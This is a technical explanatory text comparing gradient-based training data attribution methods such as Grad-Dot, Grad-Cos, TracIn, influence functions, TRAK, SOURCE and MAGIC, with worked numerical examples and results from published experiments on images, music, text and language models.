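Suppose the model predicts that a query is a cat, with probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for horse. Its residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Here are three training images whose inputs are all equally similar to the query:

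| Training image | Residual (cat, dog, horse) | Product with query's residual | Cosine with query's residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat that the model recognises | (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.023 | 0.997 |
| Horse that the model takes for a dog | (0.10, 0.85, −0.95) | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| Cat that the model takes for a dog | (−0.90, 0.85, 0.05) | 0.445 | 0.960 |

Grad-Dot ranks the misread horse above the recognised cat, while Grad-Cos ranks it far below. But Grad-Dot ranks the misread cat above both. If the query's class has some badly fitted members, one of them will tend to rank first, and Grad-Dot will pass the class test for a poor reason. This probably explains the link with model accuracy. The CIFAR-10 logistic regression was only 35% accurate, so every class had plenty of badly fitted images, and Grad-Dot passed the class test on almost every query. On the subclass test, with the same dataset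 and type of model, its success rate was 0.21, about the same as picking at random from the right merged class. A more accurate model leaves fewer examples with long gradients, and the query's class may have none.

The subclass test uses only two classes, so any two residuals point in exactly the same or exactly opposite directions and carry no information about subclasses. In a logistic regression, Grad-Cos then ranks the examples of the query's class by the similarity of their inputs alone. On CIFAR-10 it reached 0.39, not much more than the 0.31 of a plain cosine between pixels. With MobileNetV2, the largest network in the comparison, it reached 0.54 against 0.29 for pixels, so the deeper gradients carry information about subclasses.

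Hanawa and colleagues also applied the cosine to the influence function, and it usually helped. On the class test for news articles, their recurrent network's success rate rose from 0.24 to nearly 1. The small CIFAR-10 network's rate rose only from 0.10 to 0.12, so large gradient norms can't have been the only problem there.

Grad-Cos has an advantage in the class test because the gradient depends on the training label. A method that returned a random training example with the predicted label would score 100%. The hidden-layer similarities don't use the training label, so their 0.888 is more impressive than it looks next to 0.996. The subclass results are better evidence for the cosine because the model isn't trained on the subclass labels.

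### Plausible examples and actual causes

A more basic objection is that neither the class test nor the subclass test measures influence. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the tests as minimum requirements for plausibility, meaning that an explanation should convince a user, and they care about plausibility because people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make an apparent mistake. But the training example that most influenced a prediction may look nothing like the query.

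To check this, Barshan and colleagues removed each method's top training image in turn for 100 test digits and retrained the logistic regression from scratch. Removing the influence function's choice raised the query's loss by 0.0106 on average, and removing the normalised choice raised it by 0.0084. The standard errors were between 0.002 and 0.003, so this doesn't show that the outliers mattered more, but they clearly mattered. Removing the nearest neighbour in pixel space, which would probably seem the most plausible choice to a person, raised the loss by only 0.0048.

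Removing the examples ranked highest by the influence function moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing those ranked highest by the normalised score. The influence function's top examples therefore affected the query by changing the model as a whole. They are poor explanations for a user but useful to someone cleaning a dataset, and Barshan and colleagues suggest that person may want to see both lists. Grad-Dot also predicts the results of further training better than Grad-Cos does, so the cosine is not better on every measure of effect.

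High plausibility scores can also come from an easy task. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, paraphrased 988 prompts and answers from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. Grad-Cos, computed on the final model, picked the original from five similarly worded candidates 99.3% of the time. But when they gave the model the paraphrased prompt and used its own new answer as the query, accuracy fell to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. This drop doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong, because the original may not be the main cause of the new answer. Still, success with close copies is weak evidence that the method works in the usual case, where someone wants to trace what a model has just written.

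### A direction that all outputs share

An example can score high for every query because its gradient is long, but it could also do so because its gradient points in a direction that all the query gradients share. Dividing by the norm would then leave its ranking unchanged. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (Han, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on music generators. Han, Liu and colleagues were interested in royalties because, if payments followed attribution scores, a few recordings that score high for every query would earn something from every song the model produced.

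Han and colleagues fine-tuned four models, two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, on 30,000 ten-second segments of music. Each model then generated 480 pieces, and they scored every segment against every piece. They put the scores for each piece on the same scale, then averaged each segment's scores over all 480 pieces to get its global score. They also scaled each piece's gradient to length one and averaged these gradients to get the shared direction.

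The table gives the part of the variation in scores that global scores account for, which would be about 0.2% by chance. It also gives the rank correlation of Grad-Dot's global scores with two possible causes, across all 30,000 segments:

| Model | Global part, Grad-Dot | Global part, Grad-Cos | Correlation with gradient norm | Correlation with alignment to shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
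| MusicGen, small | 10.6% | 10.6% | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| MusicGen, large | 13.1% | 12.8% | −0.06 | 1.00 |
| InspireMusic, base | 36.0% | 35.9% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| InspireMusic, 1.5B | 40.3% | 40.1% | 0.15 | 0.99 |

Han and colleagues conclude that global scores follow alignment rather than the norm. They warn against reading much into the last column, because correlations near 1 largely result from how these scores work. For Grad-Cos this is true by arithmetic, since a segment's average cosine with all the pieces equals its cosine with the shared direction times a constant. Grad-Dot also multiplies by the segment's norm, so its near-perfect correlation does carry some information, namely that the norms must have differed too little to change the order much.

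The comparison between Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos is better evidence than the weak correlation with the norm. Removing the norm reduced the global part by at most 0.3 percentage points. The correlation could be near zero even if the longest gradients sat at both ends of the ranking, because a long gradient makes positive scores more positive and negative scores more negative. A correlation over 30,000 segments could also miss a few extreme outliers at the very top, where Hanawa and colleagues found them.

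Normalisation corrects for long gradients, but in these music models it barely reduces the repetition. The average cosine between a piece's gradient and the shared direction was between 0.19 and 0.29. A training segment whose gradient pointed exactly in that direction would therefore have an average Grad-Cos of 0.19 to 0.29 with the pieces, however short its gradient, and a more specific match would need a higher score to rank above it.

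Normalising therefore changes rankings much more for some models than for others. It greatly changed the results for Hanawa and colleagues' small classifiers but barely changed the global part here. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* that, for fine-tuned language models, raw and unit-length gradients agreed well on which of two documents ranks higher, but less well on the full ranking.

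In language models, a shared gradient direction may reflect the form of an answer more than its subject. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, four lettered options, and structured data. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same type of format had an average cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, while those from the same benchmark in different types of format had a cosine of about zero. A multiple-choice question about history can therefore retrieve multiple-choice questions about arithmetic, even if the gradients are scaled to length one.

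Reducing the weight of the common components deals with this more directly. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) combines this with normalisation. It reduces the weight of about 1,000 of 65,000 gradient components that are common across a task's queries, such as those produced by the question template. Han and colleagues also tested several methods that reweight gradients using the training data, and in those the global part was only 1.4% to 13.4%. Reweighting requires statistics from many gradients, so it is less simple than Grad-Dot. Han and colleagues' own correction subtracts each training example's average score over a large set of outputs, which takes less computation and works with any method.

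Subtracting the average makes a list more specific to the query, but it also removes real influence. Han and colleagues deleted the 3,000 segments with the highest global Grad-Dot scores, fine-tuned again, and compared the result with deleting 3,000 random segments. After the targeted deletion, the average log-likelihood per token of the original 480 pieces fell in all four models, by between 0.001 and 0.015. The segments at the top of every list had therefore contributed to the model's output in general. Han and colleagues suggest that this kind of influence fits a general payment for training on copyrighted music better than a royalty on any one song.

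## A decisive group of well-learned examples ranked low

Deleting the segments at the top of every list showed that they had mattered. Rankings may also fail in the opposite way, by placing the examples that determined an answer far down the list. This failure is harder to notice because nobody looks there. Demonstrating it requires a case where the cause is certain. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) built one from two image collections in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*.

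### 150 zeros among frogs and airplanes

They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros, all labelled "airplane", from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. They chose frogs and airplanes from the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes because a network trained on this pair without the zeros came closest to guessing on MNIST test images, with an error rate of 47.5%. With the zeros in the training set, the networks called every test zero an airplane. Training on the photographs alone leaves a network close to guessing, so the zeros must be responsible for this result.

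Hammoudeh and Lowd trained 30 networks from different random starts and used a random test zero as the query for each. A good score should rank the 150 training zeros above the photographs. They measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve. At each place in a ranking, precision is the share of zeros among the images up to that place, and recall is the share of the 150 zeros found by then. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. It is 1 if the zeros fill the first 150 places and about 0.015 if the order is random.

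The researchers acknowledge that the task is unrealistically easy, since a handwritten digit looks nothing like a photograph. Yet none of the four standard estimators they tried consistently put handwritten zeros in its top five. Influence functions ranked frogs first, although the prediction to explain was "airplane".

Two of the four estimators, influence functions and representer points, use only the final model. The other two are versions of TracIn, which uses the whole training path. The final-model estimators did worse than the TracIn versions by up to a factor of ten. The checkpoint version of TracIn did best.

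Grad-Dot was not among the four methods tested, but the result is relevant to it because the influence function uses the same formula with an inverse Hessian added. The estimate of that inverse can diverge on deep networks, and Hammoudeh and Lowd had to tune two settings to prevent this. The inverse may therefore account for some of the influence function's poor result, and that part wouldn't apply to Grad-Dot.

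### The low-loss penalty

Their explanation for the failure starts from the chain rule. Let a be the network's output before it becomes a probability. Then

∇ℓ(θ, z) = (∂ℓ/∂a) · ∇a(θ, z)

The first factor generalizes the error term in the earlier formulas for squared and cross-entropy loss, and it shrinks as the model fits the example. The second factor is the output gradient. All four estimators contain the first factor, so they all have what Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty.

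They prove that, for models with a single output, the example with the lower loss of any two also has the smaller derivative, provided the loss is a smooth, strictly convex function of the output and either always falls as the output rises or is symmetric around zero. A convex curve that only falls, such as logistic loss, gets flatter as it falls, so a lower point is a flatter one. A symmetric convex curve, such as squared error, does the same on each side of its lowest point.

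For logistic loss the relation is exact, because the loss is −ln p and the size of the derivative is 1 − p, where p is again the probability of the correct label:

| Probability of the correct label | Loss | Size of the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Once the loss is below about 0.1, the loss and its derivative are nearly equal in size, so an example with a thousandth of another's loss has about a thousandth of its derivative. In the experiment, the median loss of the zeros was often several orders of magnitude below that of many photographs, and the gradient norms followed the losses closely. A photograph whose label has a probability of 0.9 can outrank a zero whose label has a probability of 0.9999, even if the photograph's output gradient is a hundred times less similar to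 the query's.

This also explains why the path-based estimators did better. They include checkpoints from early in training, before the networks had learned the zeros. But the penalty still makes their scores erratic. Within the third epoch alone, the zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude. The version of TracIn that credits an example only when it appears in a batch therefore gave much more credit to zeros that appeared early in that epoch.

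The theorem has limits. It covers only the derivative with respect to the output, and the other factor in the gradient also differs between examples. With more than two classes, even the derivative can break the pattern. Take one example with a probability of 0.5 on the correct class and 0.5 on a single wrong one, and another with 0.45 on the correct class and 0.275 on each of two wrong ones. The first has the lower loss but the longer derivative, 0.71 against 0.67. Such exceptions are mild, though, and they disappear as the probability of the correct class approaches one. (In language models the factor applies to each token separately, as Yu and colleagues point out.)

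A long gradient does change the model a lot, so Hammoudeh and Lowd don't conclude that gradient length is irrelevant. A tiny Grad-Dot score for a zero also still correctly predicts the effect of further training.

### Why large groups get small scores

The zeros end up with such low losses because there are 150 of them and the network learns the same thing from each, so each training step on one also lowers the loss on the other 149. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a group effect.

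A model with one parameter shows how strong this effect can be. Let w be the model's log-odds that a handwritten zero is an airplane, so w = 0 means a probability of 0.5. The training zeros are identical and all labelled "airplane". Training minimises the sum of their logistic losses plus a small penalty of 0.05w², which keeps w from growing without limit. The query is another zero.

| | 1 training zero | 150 training zeros |
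|---|---|---|
| Probability of "airplane" for the query | 0.837 | 0.996 |
| Error left on each training zero | 0.163 | 0.0037 |
| Grad-Dot of each training zero | 0.027 | 0.000014 |
| Rise in the query's loss without one of them | 0.515 | 0.000021 |
| Rise in the query's loss without all of them | 0.515 | 0.689 |

Training on 150 zeros instead of one makes the prediction firmer, but it also makes each zero's Grad-Dot score about 1,900 times smaller. A stray photograph with an error of 0.163 would then rank above all 150 zeros if its output gradient overlapped with the query's by just 3%.

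The fourth row matters for judging the original experiment. Removing one zero changes almost nothing, as with any example that has many copies, and in this toy model the influence function predicts the tiny rise in loss correctly to two digits. But the 150 individual predictions sum to 0.003, and removing the whole group raises the loss by more than 200 times that. Hammoudeh and Lowd report in their survey that the influence of a related group is usually at least the sum of its members' influences and can be far larger.

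*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects the sum by adding a term for each pair of examples in a group, which measures how similarly the two affect the query. The method was tested on groups of similar examples, in six combinations of dataset and model. In all six, the correction improved the rank correlation between the predicted effects and those found by retraining without each group, by up to 0.67. However, in logistic regression the term for a pair is proportional to both examples' errors, so it also shrinks when the model has learned the group well. In the toy model above, the correction raises the predicted effect of removing all 150 zeros only from 0.0032 to 0.0045, while the true effect is 0.689.

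If group effects lower the scores, larger groups should be harder to find. Hammoudeh and Lowd varied the size of planted groups in other datasets, and their results partly support this. With the checkpoint version of TracIn, the area under the curve fell from 0.77 to 0.64 as the number of planted recordings in a set of spoken digits rose from 10 to 30. In a set of film reviews, it fell from 0.58 to 0.32 as the group grew from 10 to 50, although the results varied a lot between trials. Chance alone would have raised the area, since a larger group is easier to hit at random. But with influence functions, the area for the spoken digits rose from 0.57 to 0.70 as the group grew, so group size can't be the only factor.

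### Scaling the gradients to length one

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is renormalisation, which divides every gradient in a score by its length. Renormalising Grad-Dot gives Grad-Cos, and renormalising TracIn gives a weighted sum of cosines over the checkpoints, which they call GAS (gradient aggregated similarity). In the experiment with the zeros, every renormalised estimator beat its original, improving the area under the curve by up to 25 times, and GAS did best by a wide margin. The top five examples under the renormalised estimators were consistently zeros.

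When TracIn sums scores over several checkpoints, scaling the query's gradient also matters. Without scaling, TracIn gives almost no weight to checkpoints where the model already confidently predicts the query's label.

Scaling the whole gradient removes both the low-loss penalty and differences in the length of the output gradient. To separate the two, Hammoudeh and Lowd divided TracIn's gradients only by the size of the loss derivative. On the zeros this gave an average area of 0.998, better than GAS. This is the clearest evidence that the loss derivative caused the low rankings, because the rest of the gradient kept its length. For a model with one output, the division leaves the output gradient with a plus or minus sign, which is close to the label-free similarity that Charpiat and colleagues built in 2019. On film reviews, with a language model of 125 million parameters, scaling the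 whole gradient worked better. The output gradients of a model that large can also differ a lot in length.

Scaling the whole gradient by a single factor can still let a few layers dominate the score. In one of the paper's image networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the query's gradient norm. Layerwise renormalisation scales each layer's part of the gradient to length one separately, so the score becomes an equally weighted sum of cosines, one per layer. For influence functions, this raised the area by up to 3.5 times over ordinary renormalisation. For GAS, it helped on some datasets and hurt slightly on others.

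Most of these results use many checkpoints, but a supplementary test used the final model alone, which makes the score Grad-Cos. The table shows the range of average areas for finding planted groups in three settings:

| Setting | Grad-Cos on the final model | Cosines summed over checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, network trained from scratch | 0.86 to 1.00 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Film reviews, fine-tuned language model | 0.89 to 0.99 | 1.00 |
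| Photographs, fine-tuned network | 0.60 to 0.84 | 0.89 to 0.96 |

In a similar test on film reviews, the ordinary influence function reached 0.005. The final gradients of a well-learned group can therefore still point in the right direction even when they are too short to produce a high dot product. Someone with only the final model can recover much of the lost ranking by switching to the cosine, with almost no extra computation. In the last row's setting, however, gradients taken before fine-tuning gave 0.77 to 0.91, better than those taken at the end.

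### Removing the top-ranked images and retraining

Planted groups are unusual, and a handwritten zero among photographs is an extreme case. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore ran another test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They pre-trained a network on eight classes and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. They chose a test image for the query that such networks misclassified 10 to 20% of the time, so that a small change in the data could have a visible effect. For each estimator, they removed the images it ranked highest, fine-tuned 20 new networks from the same starting point, and counted how many misclassified the query. They did this 30 times for each of five pairs of classes.

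Removing the images that influence functions or either version of TracIn ranked highest did much more damage than removing random images. Using the renormalised rankings did at least as much damage as using the originals, at every removal size. Layerwise renormalisation worked best overall, though GAS with ordinary renormalisation did slightly better when a large part of the training set was removed. For influence functions, the advantage of renormalisation narrowed once about a tenth of the data was removed.

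This seems to conflict with Barshan and colleagues' digit experiment, in which removing the original influence function's top image raised the query's loss slightly more than removing the normalised version's top image. But that experiment removed one image at a time. A single removal has the largest effect when no other image provides the same information, and such an image tends to have a high loss. Removing hundreds of images can remove a whole group that the model has learned well. Dividing by the norm may therefore help find groups even if it doesn't help find single examples. The ordinary-data test used the influence function and TracIn, so here too the result applies to Grad-Dot only through the shared formula.

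### Later tests of unit-length gradients

Later work has mostly confirmed the complaint about high-loss examples. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, the top ten training images for a test image were visually similar when ranked by Grad-Cos but often outliers when ranked by influence functions.

*Under the Influence* is a harder test because, as with the zeros, it first checks that a group matters. The researchers trained a second language model without any of the training sentences that had a given grammatical pattern. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. The full model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, preferred the correct sentence in 86% of test pairs, and the model without those sentences did so in 54%, close to guessing. The researchers then scored the training sentences with three methods, all using unit-length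 gradients. Gradient similarity at the final model consistently performed worse than the other two methods, which also correct for curvature.

Gradient similarity failed even a lenient check on the negation pattern. For each training sentence, the researchers took its score for a correct test sentence and subtracted its score for the incorrect twin. The average difference should be larger for sentences that contain the pattern than for the rest of the corpus, but with gradient similarity it wasn't always. The study didn't include a version with the original gradient lengths, so its results don't show whether scaling helped or hurt. They do show that a cosine can miss a group that retraining has proved important, so the low-loss penalty isn't the only reason such groups rank low.

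For questions about facts, 22% of the top ten sentences from one of the curvature-corrected methods were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers also attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length. If a sentence's gradient is a sum of perpendicular token gradients of equal length, and only one token matters to the query, a 5-token fragment can reach a cosine of 0.45, while a 40-token sentence can't exceed 0.16.

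## Predicting the effect of retraining

Planting a group of images, or training a language model without certain sentences, gives a definite answer for a few special queries. For ordinary queries, researchers usually use the linear datamodeling score to compare attribution scores with the results of retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed this score along with an attribution method also named TRAK.

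### From scores to a rank correlation

For one query, the calculation has four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. Park and colleagues draw 100, each with half of the data.
2. Train new models on each subset and record their output on the query, such as the log-odds of the correct label. Park and colleagues train five models per subset and average their outputs.
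3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Take the Spearman rank correlation between the predicted and recorded outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The average over many queries is the method's final result.

Here is an invented example with four training examples. A method gives A a score of 5, B 3, C 1 and D −2, and we retrain on each of the six possible pairs:

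| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 8 | 1 | 2.1 | 3 |
| A, C | 6 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B, C | 4 | 3 | 2.2 | 2 |
| A, D | 3 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| B, D | 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| C, D | −1 | 6 | 0.4 | 6 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 6, which gives a correlation of 1 − 6 × 6/(6 × 35) = 0.83. The scores misrank the pair A and B because the two are near duplicates here, so a model gains little from having both. No four fixed scores could give a correlation of 1. Ranking A and B together below B and C requires a higher score for C than for A, but ranking A and D above C and D requires a higher score for A than for C.

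Only the order of the sums matters. Doubling every score leaves that order unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every score, because all subsets have the same size. A method can therefore reach 1 even if it gets the size of every effect wrong.

Large scores dominate the sums. Suppose 5,000 training examples have scores that typically lie 0.02 from zero, and one outlier has a score of 2. Whether a random half of the data includes the outlier then accounts for two thirds of the variance in the predictions. The long gradients that put the same few images at the top of every list could distort these predictions too, so we might expect Grad-Cos to do better than Grad-Dot.

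### Results in the dattri benchmark

Deng and colleagues tested both scores on five combinations of model and data, most with 5,000 training examples. They retrained one model on each of 50 random halves. For the two models of handwritten digits, they also carried out all 5,000 leave-one-out retrainings. Their summary grades each method as similar to random (−), better than random (+) or much better (++):

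| Method | Random halves, linear model | Random halves, neural networks | Leave-one-out, linear model | Leave-one-out, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | + | + | + | − |
| Grad-Cos | + | + | + | − |
| TracIn | + | + | + | − |
| Influence function (conjugate gradients) | ++ | + | ++ | − |
| TRAK | ++ | ++ | ++ | − |

On the logistic regression, a linear model, every method beat chance, and most versions of the influence function did best. TRAK matched them when it averaged over ten or more trained models. On a small network trained on digits, with 110,000 parameters, most linear datamodeling scores were much lower, and TRAK with 50 models scored highest.

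The other three models were a network that tells cats from dogs, a transformer that generates piano music, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. On all three, only TRAK achieved more than a trivial score, and it needed several models to do so. The plus for Grad-Dot on neural networks therefore seems to come from the small digit network.

These grades are coarse, but Grad-Dot gets the same ones as TracIn throughout, even though TracIn with ten checkpoints took 2,250 seconds on the cat-and-dog network and Grad-Dot took 227. Grad-Cos doesn't get a better grade than Grad-Dot.

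### Why wrong labels are easier to find

Deng and colleagues also flipped some training labels and ranked the examples by self-influence. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random mislabelled example ranks above a random correct one. Grad-Dot did much better than chance on the linear model and better than chance on the digit network. Grad-Cos can't rank examples by self-influence, because every example has a cosine of 1 with itself.

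For Grad-Dot, the search for wrong labels uses only the length of each gradient. Rotating every training example's gradient to its own random direction, without changing its length, would leave the self-influence ranking the same, so the search would find just as many wrong labels. But the dot products with any query would become random, and the linear datamodeling score would fall to about zero.

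The search for wrong labels can also fail. On a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, only TRAK beat chance. TracIn did not, although it had found most of the wrong labels when Pruthi and colleagues ran the search on the same dataset.

### What the Hessian adds

Removing an example takes away its push on the parameters, but the remaining examples keep pushing. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, work out what is left of the change at the end of training. They assume K steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, during which the average gradients and the curvature stay roughly constant. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature σ, the final shift is proportional to the removed example's gradient in that direction times

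(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

If ηKσ is small, this expression is close to ηK, which is the same for every direction, so it matches Grad-Dot's equal weighting. If ηKσ is large, it is close to 1/σ, the weight that the inverse Hessian in the influence function gives to each direction. Grad-Dot therefore fits very short training, while the influence function fits training that has run to convergence.

Suppose ηK = 10 and the loss has one steep direction with curvature 1 and one flat direction with curvature 0.01. The query's gradient is 1 in both directions. Example X has a gradient of 0.5 in the steep direction only, and example Y has a gradient of 0.1 in the flat direction only.

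| | Weight, steep direction | Weight, flat direction | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Bae and colleagues' formula | 1.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Influence function, no damping | 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 |

Grad-Dot ranks X first, but under the formula, removing Y has nearly twice the effect of removing X. Y's updates in the flat direction are small, but almost nothing counteracts them, so they add up over the whole run. The influence function gets the order right but overstates Y's effect about tenfold, because it assumes that training converged in the flat direction. Adding a damping constant of 1/(ηK) = 0.1 to both curvatures gives weights of 0.9 and 9.1, close to the formula's.

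Bae and colleagues turned this into a method, SOURCE, which splits training into a few segments and applies the formula to each. They compared it with other methods on a three-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes:

| Method | Uses the training path | Corrects for curvature | Score, one model | Score, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of last hidden layer | No | No | 0.03 | 0.04 |
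| Hydra | Yes | No | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn, six checkpoints | Yes | No | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | No | Yes | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | Yes | Yes | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra adds up gradient products over every training step. Bae and colleagues didn't test Grad-Dot, and the closest method in their table is TracIn. The influence function at the final model does better than both methods that follow the training path without curvature, so on this network leaving out the Hessian seems to hurt accuracy more than leaving out the checkpoints. The hidden-layer cosine retrieved training examples of the right class for 89% of queries in Hanawa and colleagues' tests, but here it predicts almost nothing about the effect of retraining.

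TRAK shows the role of curvature in another way, because its formula is so close to Grad-Dot's. Let f be the log-odds of the correct label, p its probability, and Φ the matrix whose rows are the training examples' gradients of f, after random projection. For a single model, TRAK's score is

TRAK(z, q) = (1 − p(z)) · ∇f(q) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ ∇f(z)

The loss gradient is −(1 − p)∇f, so if we replace the inverse matrix with the identity, the formula gives the same ranking as Grad-Dot on the projected gradients. TRAK then averages over models trained on different random halves of the data and sometimes sets small scores to zero.

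Park and colleagues measured a linear datamodeling score of 0.271 for TRAK and 0.056 for TracIn on CIFAR-10, using 20 models for each. On ImageNet, TRAK reached 0.188 with 100 models and TracIn 0.008 with one. But TRAK's inverse matrix isn't enough by itself, since TRAK with a single model does worse than TracIn in Bae and colleagues' table.

TRAK keeps the factor 1 − p, which causes the low-loss penalty, and still predicts the effect of retraining far better than TracIn. Park and colleagues also tried GAS, the unit-length version of TracIn that found the planted zeros well, and its results were generally indistinguishable from TracIn's. So gradient length doesn't seem to be the main problem when predicting the effect of random changes to the data.

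### Training in several stages

Many models train on one dataset and then another. Grad-Dot gives an example the same score whichever stage used it. Under Bae and colleagues' formula, the second stage multiplies whatever effect a first-stage example still has by e^(−ηKσ). If the second stage also has ηK = 10 and the same curvatures, this factor is 0.00005 in the steep direction and 0.9 in the flat one. If X and Y were used in the first stage, X's effect falls from 0.5 to almost zero, while Y still has an effect of 0.86. If X was used in the second stage, its effect is still 0.5.

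To test this, Bae and colleagues trained one network on digits at four angles of rotation, then on digits at a fifth. They trained another on photographs, cartoons and sketches, then on paintings. The queries came from the second dataset, and each method had to predict the effect of removing data from the first. The influence function and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so the researchers combined the two datasets for those methods. SOURCE did best, and its one-model version usually beat the others' ten-model versions.

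They also trained some models for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. TracIn beat the influence function on these models, which fits the formula because equal weights are a better approximation when training is short. But Grad-Dot may still be unreliable for short runs, since a single-checkpoint dot product failed on the short stretches of training that Lee and colleagues tested.

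### Which layers to use

Using the gradients of only some layers saves time and storage. Yeh, Taly and colleagues argued in *First Is Better than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) that the best choice for language models is the first layer, the word embeddings, which turn each token into a vector. Their reason was cancellation. If two training examples push a weight by 5 and −4.9, the weight moves by only 0.1, yet its gradients can give both examples large scores. The photograph with two maps shifted in opposite directions is an example of this.

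One measure of cancellation is the total size of the individual pushes divided by the size of the resulting movement, which is 9.9/0.1 = 99 here. Embeddings have little cancellation because, apart from special markers, a token's vector gets a gradient only from texts that contain the token. But if influence is computed from embeddings alone, two texts with no tokens in common score zero, even if they mean the same thing.

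Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute both the reason and the recommendation. They added noise to eight text datasets, fine-tuned four language models on them, and scored the training examples separately for each group of layers. They then removed the 30% with the lowest scores and fine-tuned again. One of their scores, which they call TracIn, is a plain gradient dot product at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so it is nearly the same as Grad-Dot.

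Embeddings had the least cancellation, but cancellation hardly predicted accuracy after cleaning. For the dot product, the rank correlation between the two was 0 to 0.1 in the three models with reported values. The best layers for the dot product were the embeddings in RoBERTa-Large (the smallest model), the first quarter of the attention layers in Mistral 7B, and the second quarter in Qwen-2.5 1.5B. On Llama-3.2 1B, no choice of layers beat removing examples at random.

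The last layer usually did worst, but this depended on how the scores were combined. In one variant, each validation example voted for the training examples with the lowest scores, so that a few very large scores couldn't dominate as they can in an average. With voting, the dot product on Mistral's last layer rose from 12th place to joint first.

The two papers test slightly different things. The 2022 paper measured how removing a query's own strongest opponents changes the prediction for that query, while the 2025 paper measured overall accuracy after a general clean-up. Neither ranks layers by the linear datamodeling score. The newer results are a good reason not to choose layers by cancellation, but they don't show which layers best predict the effect of retraining on a single query.

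### When the noise is larger than the effect

One objection to using retraining as the standard is that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds also give different outputs, and this difference may be much larger than the effect of one example.

Suppose that removing one example typically changes the query's loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. To measure that change with a standard error of 0.0005, we would need 20,000 training runs with the example and 20,000 without it. The objection is therefore right for single examples. Bae and colleagues saw the correlation drop sharply for every method when the subsets left out only one example. The minus signs for leave-one-out on the digit network may therefore reflect noise more than bad scores, and they are weak evidence about Grad-Dot in particular.

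Retraining on random halves of the data makes the signal larger. If 5,000 examples each affect the loss by 0.001 and their effects add up independently, the loss varies between halves with a standard deviation of 0.035. This is still smaller than the standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, so with one training run per half, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only about 0.58. With five runs per half, the limit rises to about 0.85. A linear datamodeling score of 0.3 can therefore be better than it looks, and scores from papers that use different numbers of runs per half are not comparable.

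However, noise alone doesn't explain the weak results of dot products. The FashionMNIST test compared every method against the same retrained models, and SOURCE scored 0.46 while TracIn scored 0.20.

### How far behind the best methods

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same data gives exactly the same model. They built MAGIC to predict how this particular training run would have ended with different data. Lee and colleagues later tested it on arithmetic.

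MAGIC was tested by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. On CIFAR-10, it reached a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the others did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while the other methods' predictions were wrong by orders of magnitude.

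The other methods were TRAK and the EK-FAC influence function, which both usually beat plain dot products, so Grad-Dot is probably even further behind MAGIC. In Lee and colleagues' short arithmetic runs, a single-checkpoint dot product trailed MAGIC by more than half the scale.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, which is about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU for the CIFAR-10 network. A thousand queries take a thousand times as much, whereas Grad-Dot can score them all in one pass over the training data. MAGIC's predictions also get worse as the share of training data removed grows towards 20%, because they extrapolate linearly from the full dataset. Someone who has only downloaded a finished model can't use MAGIC, and the method works only if small changes in the data weights affect the result smoothly, which may require changing the training procedure.

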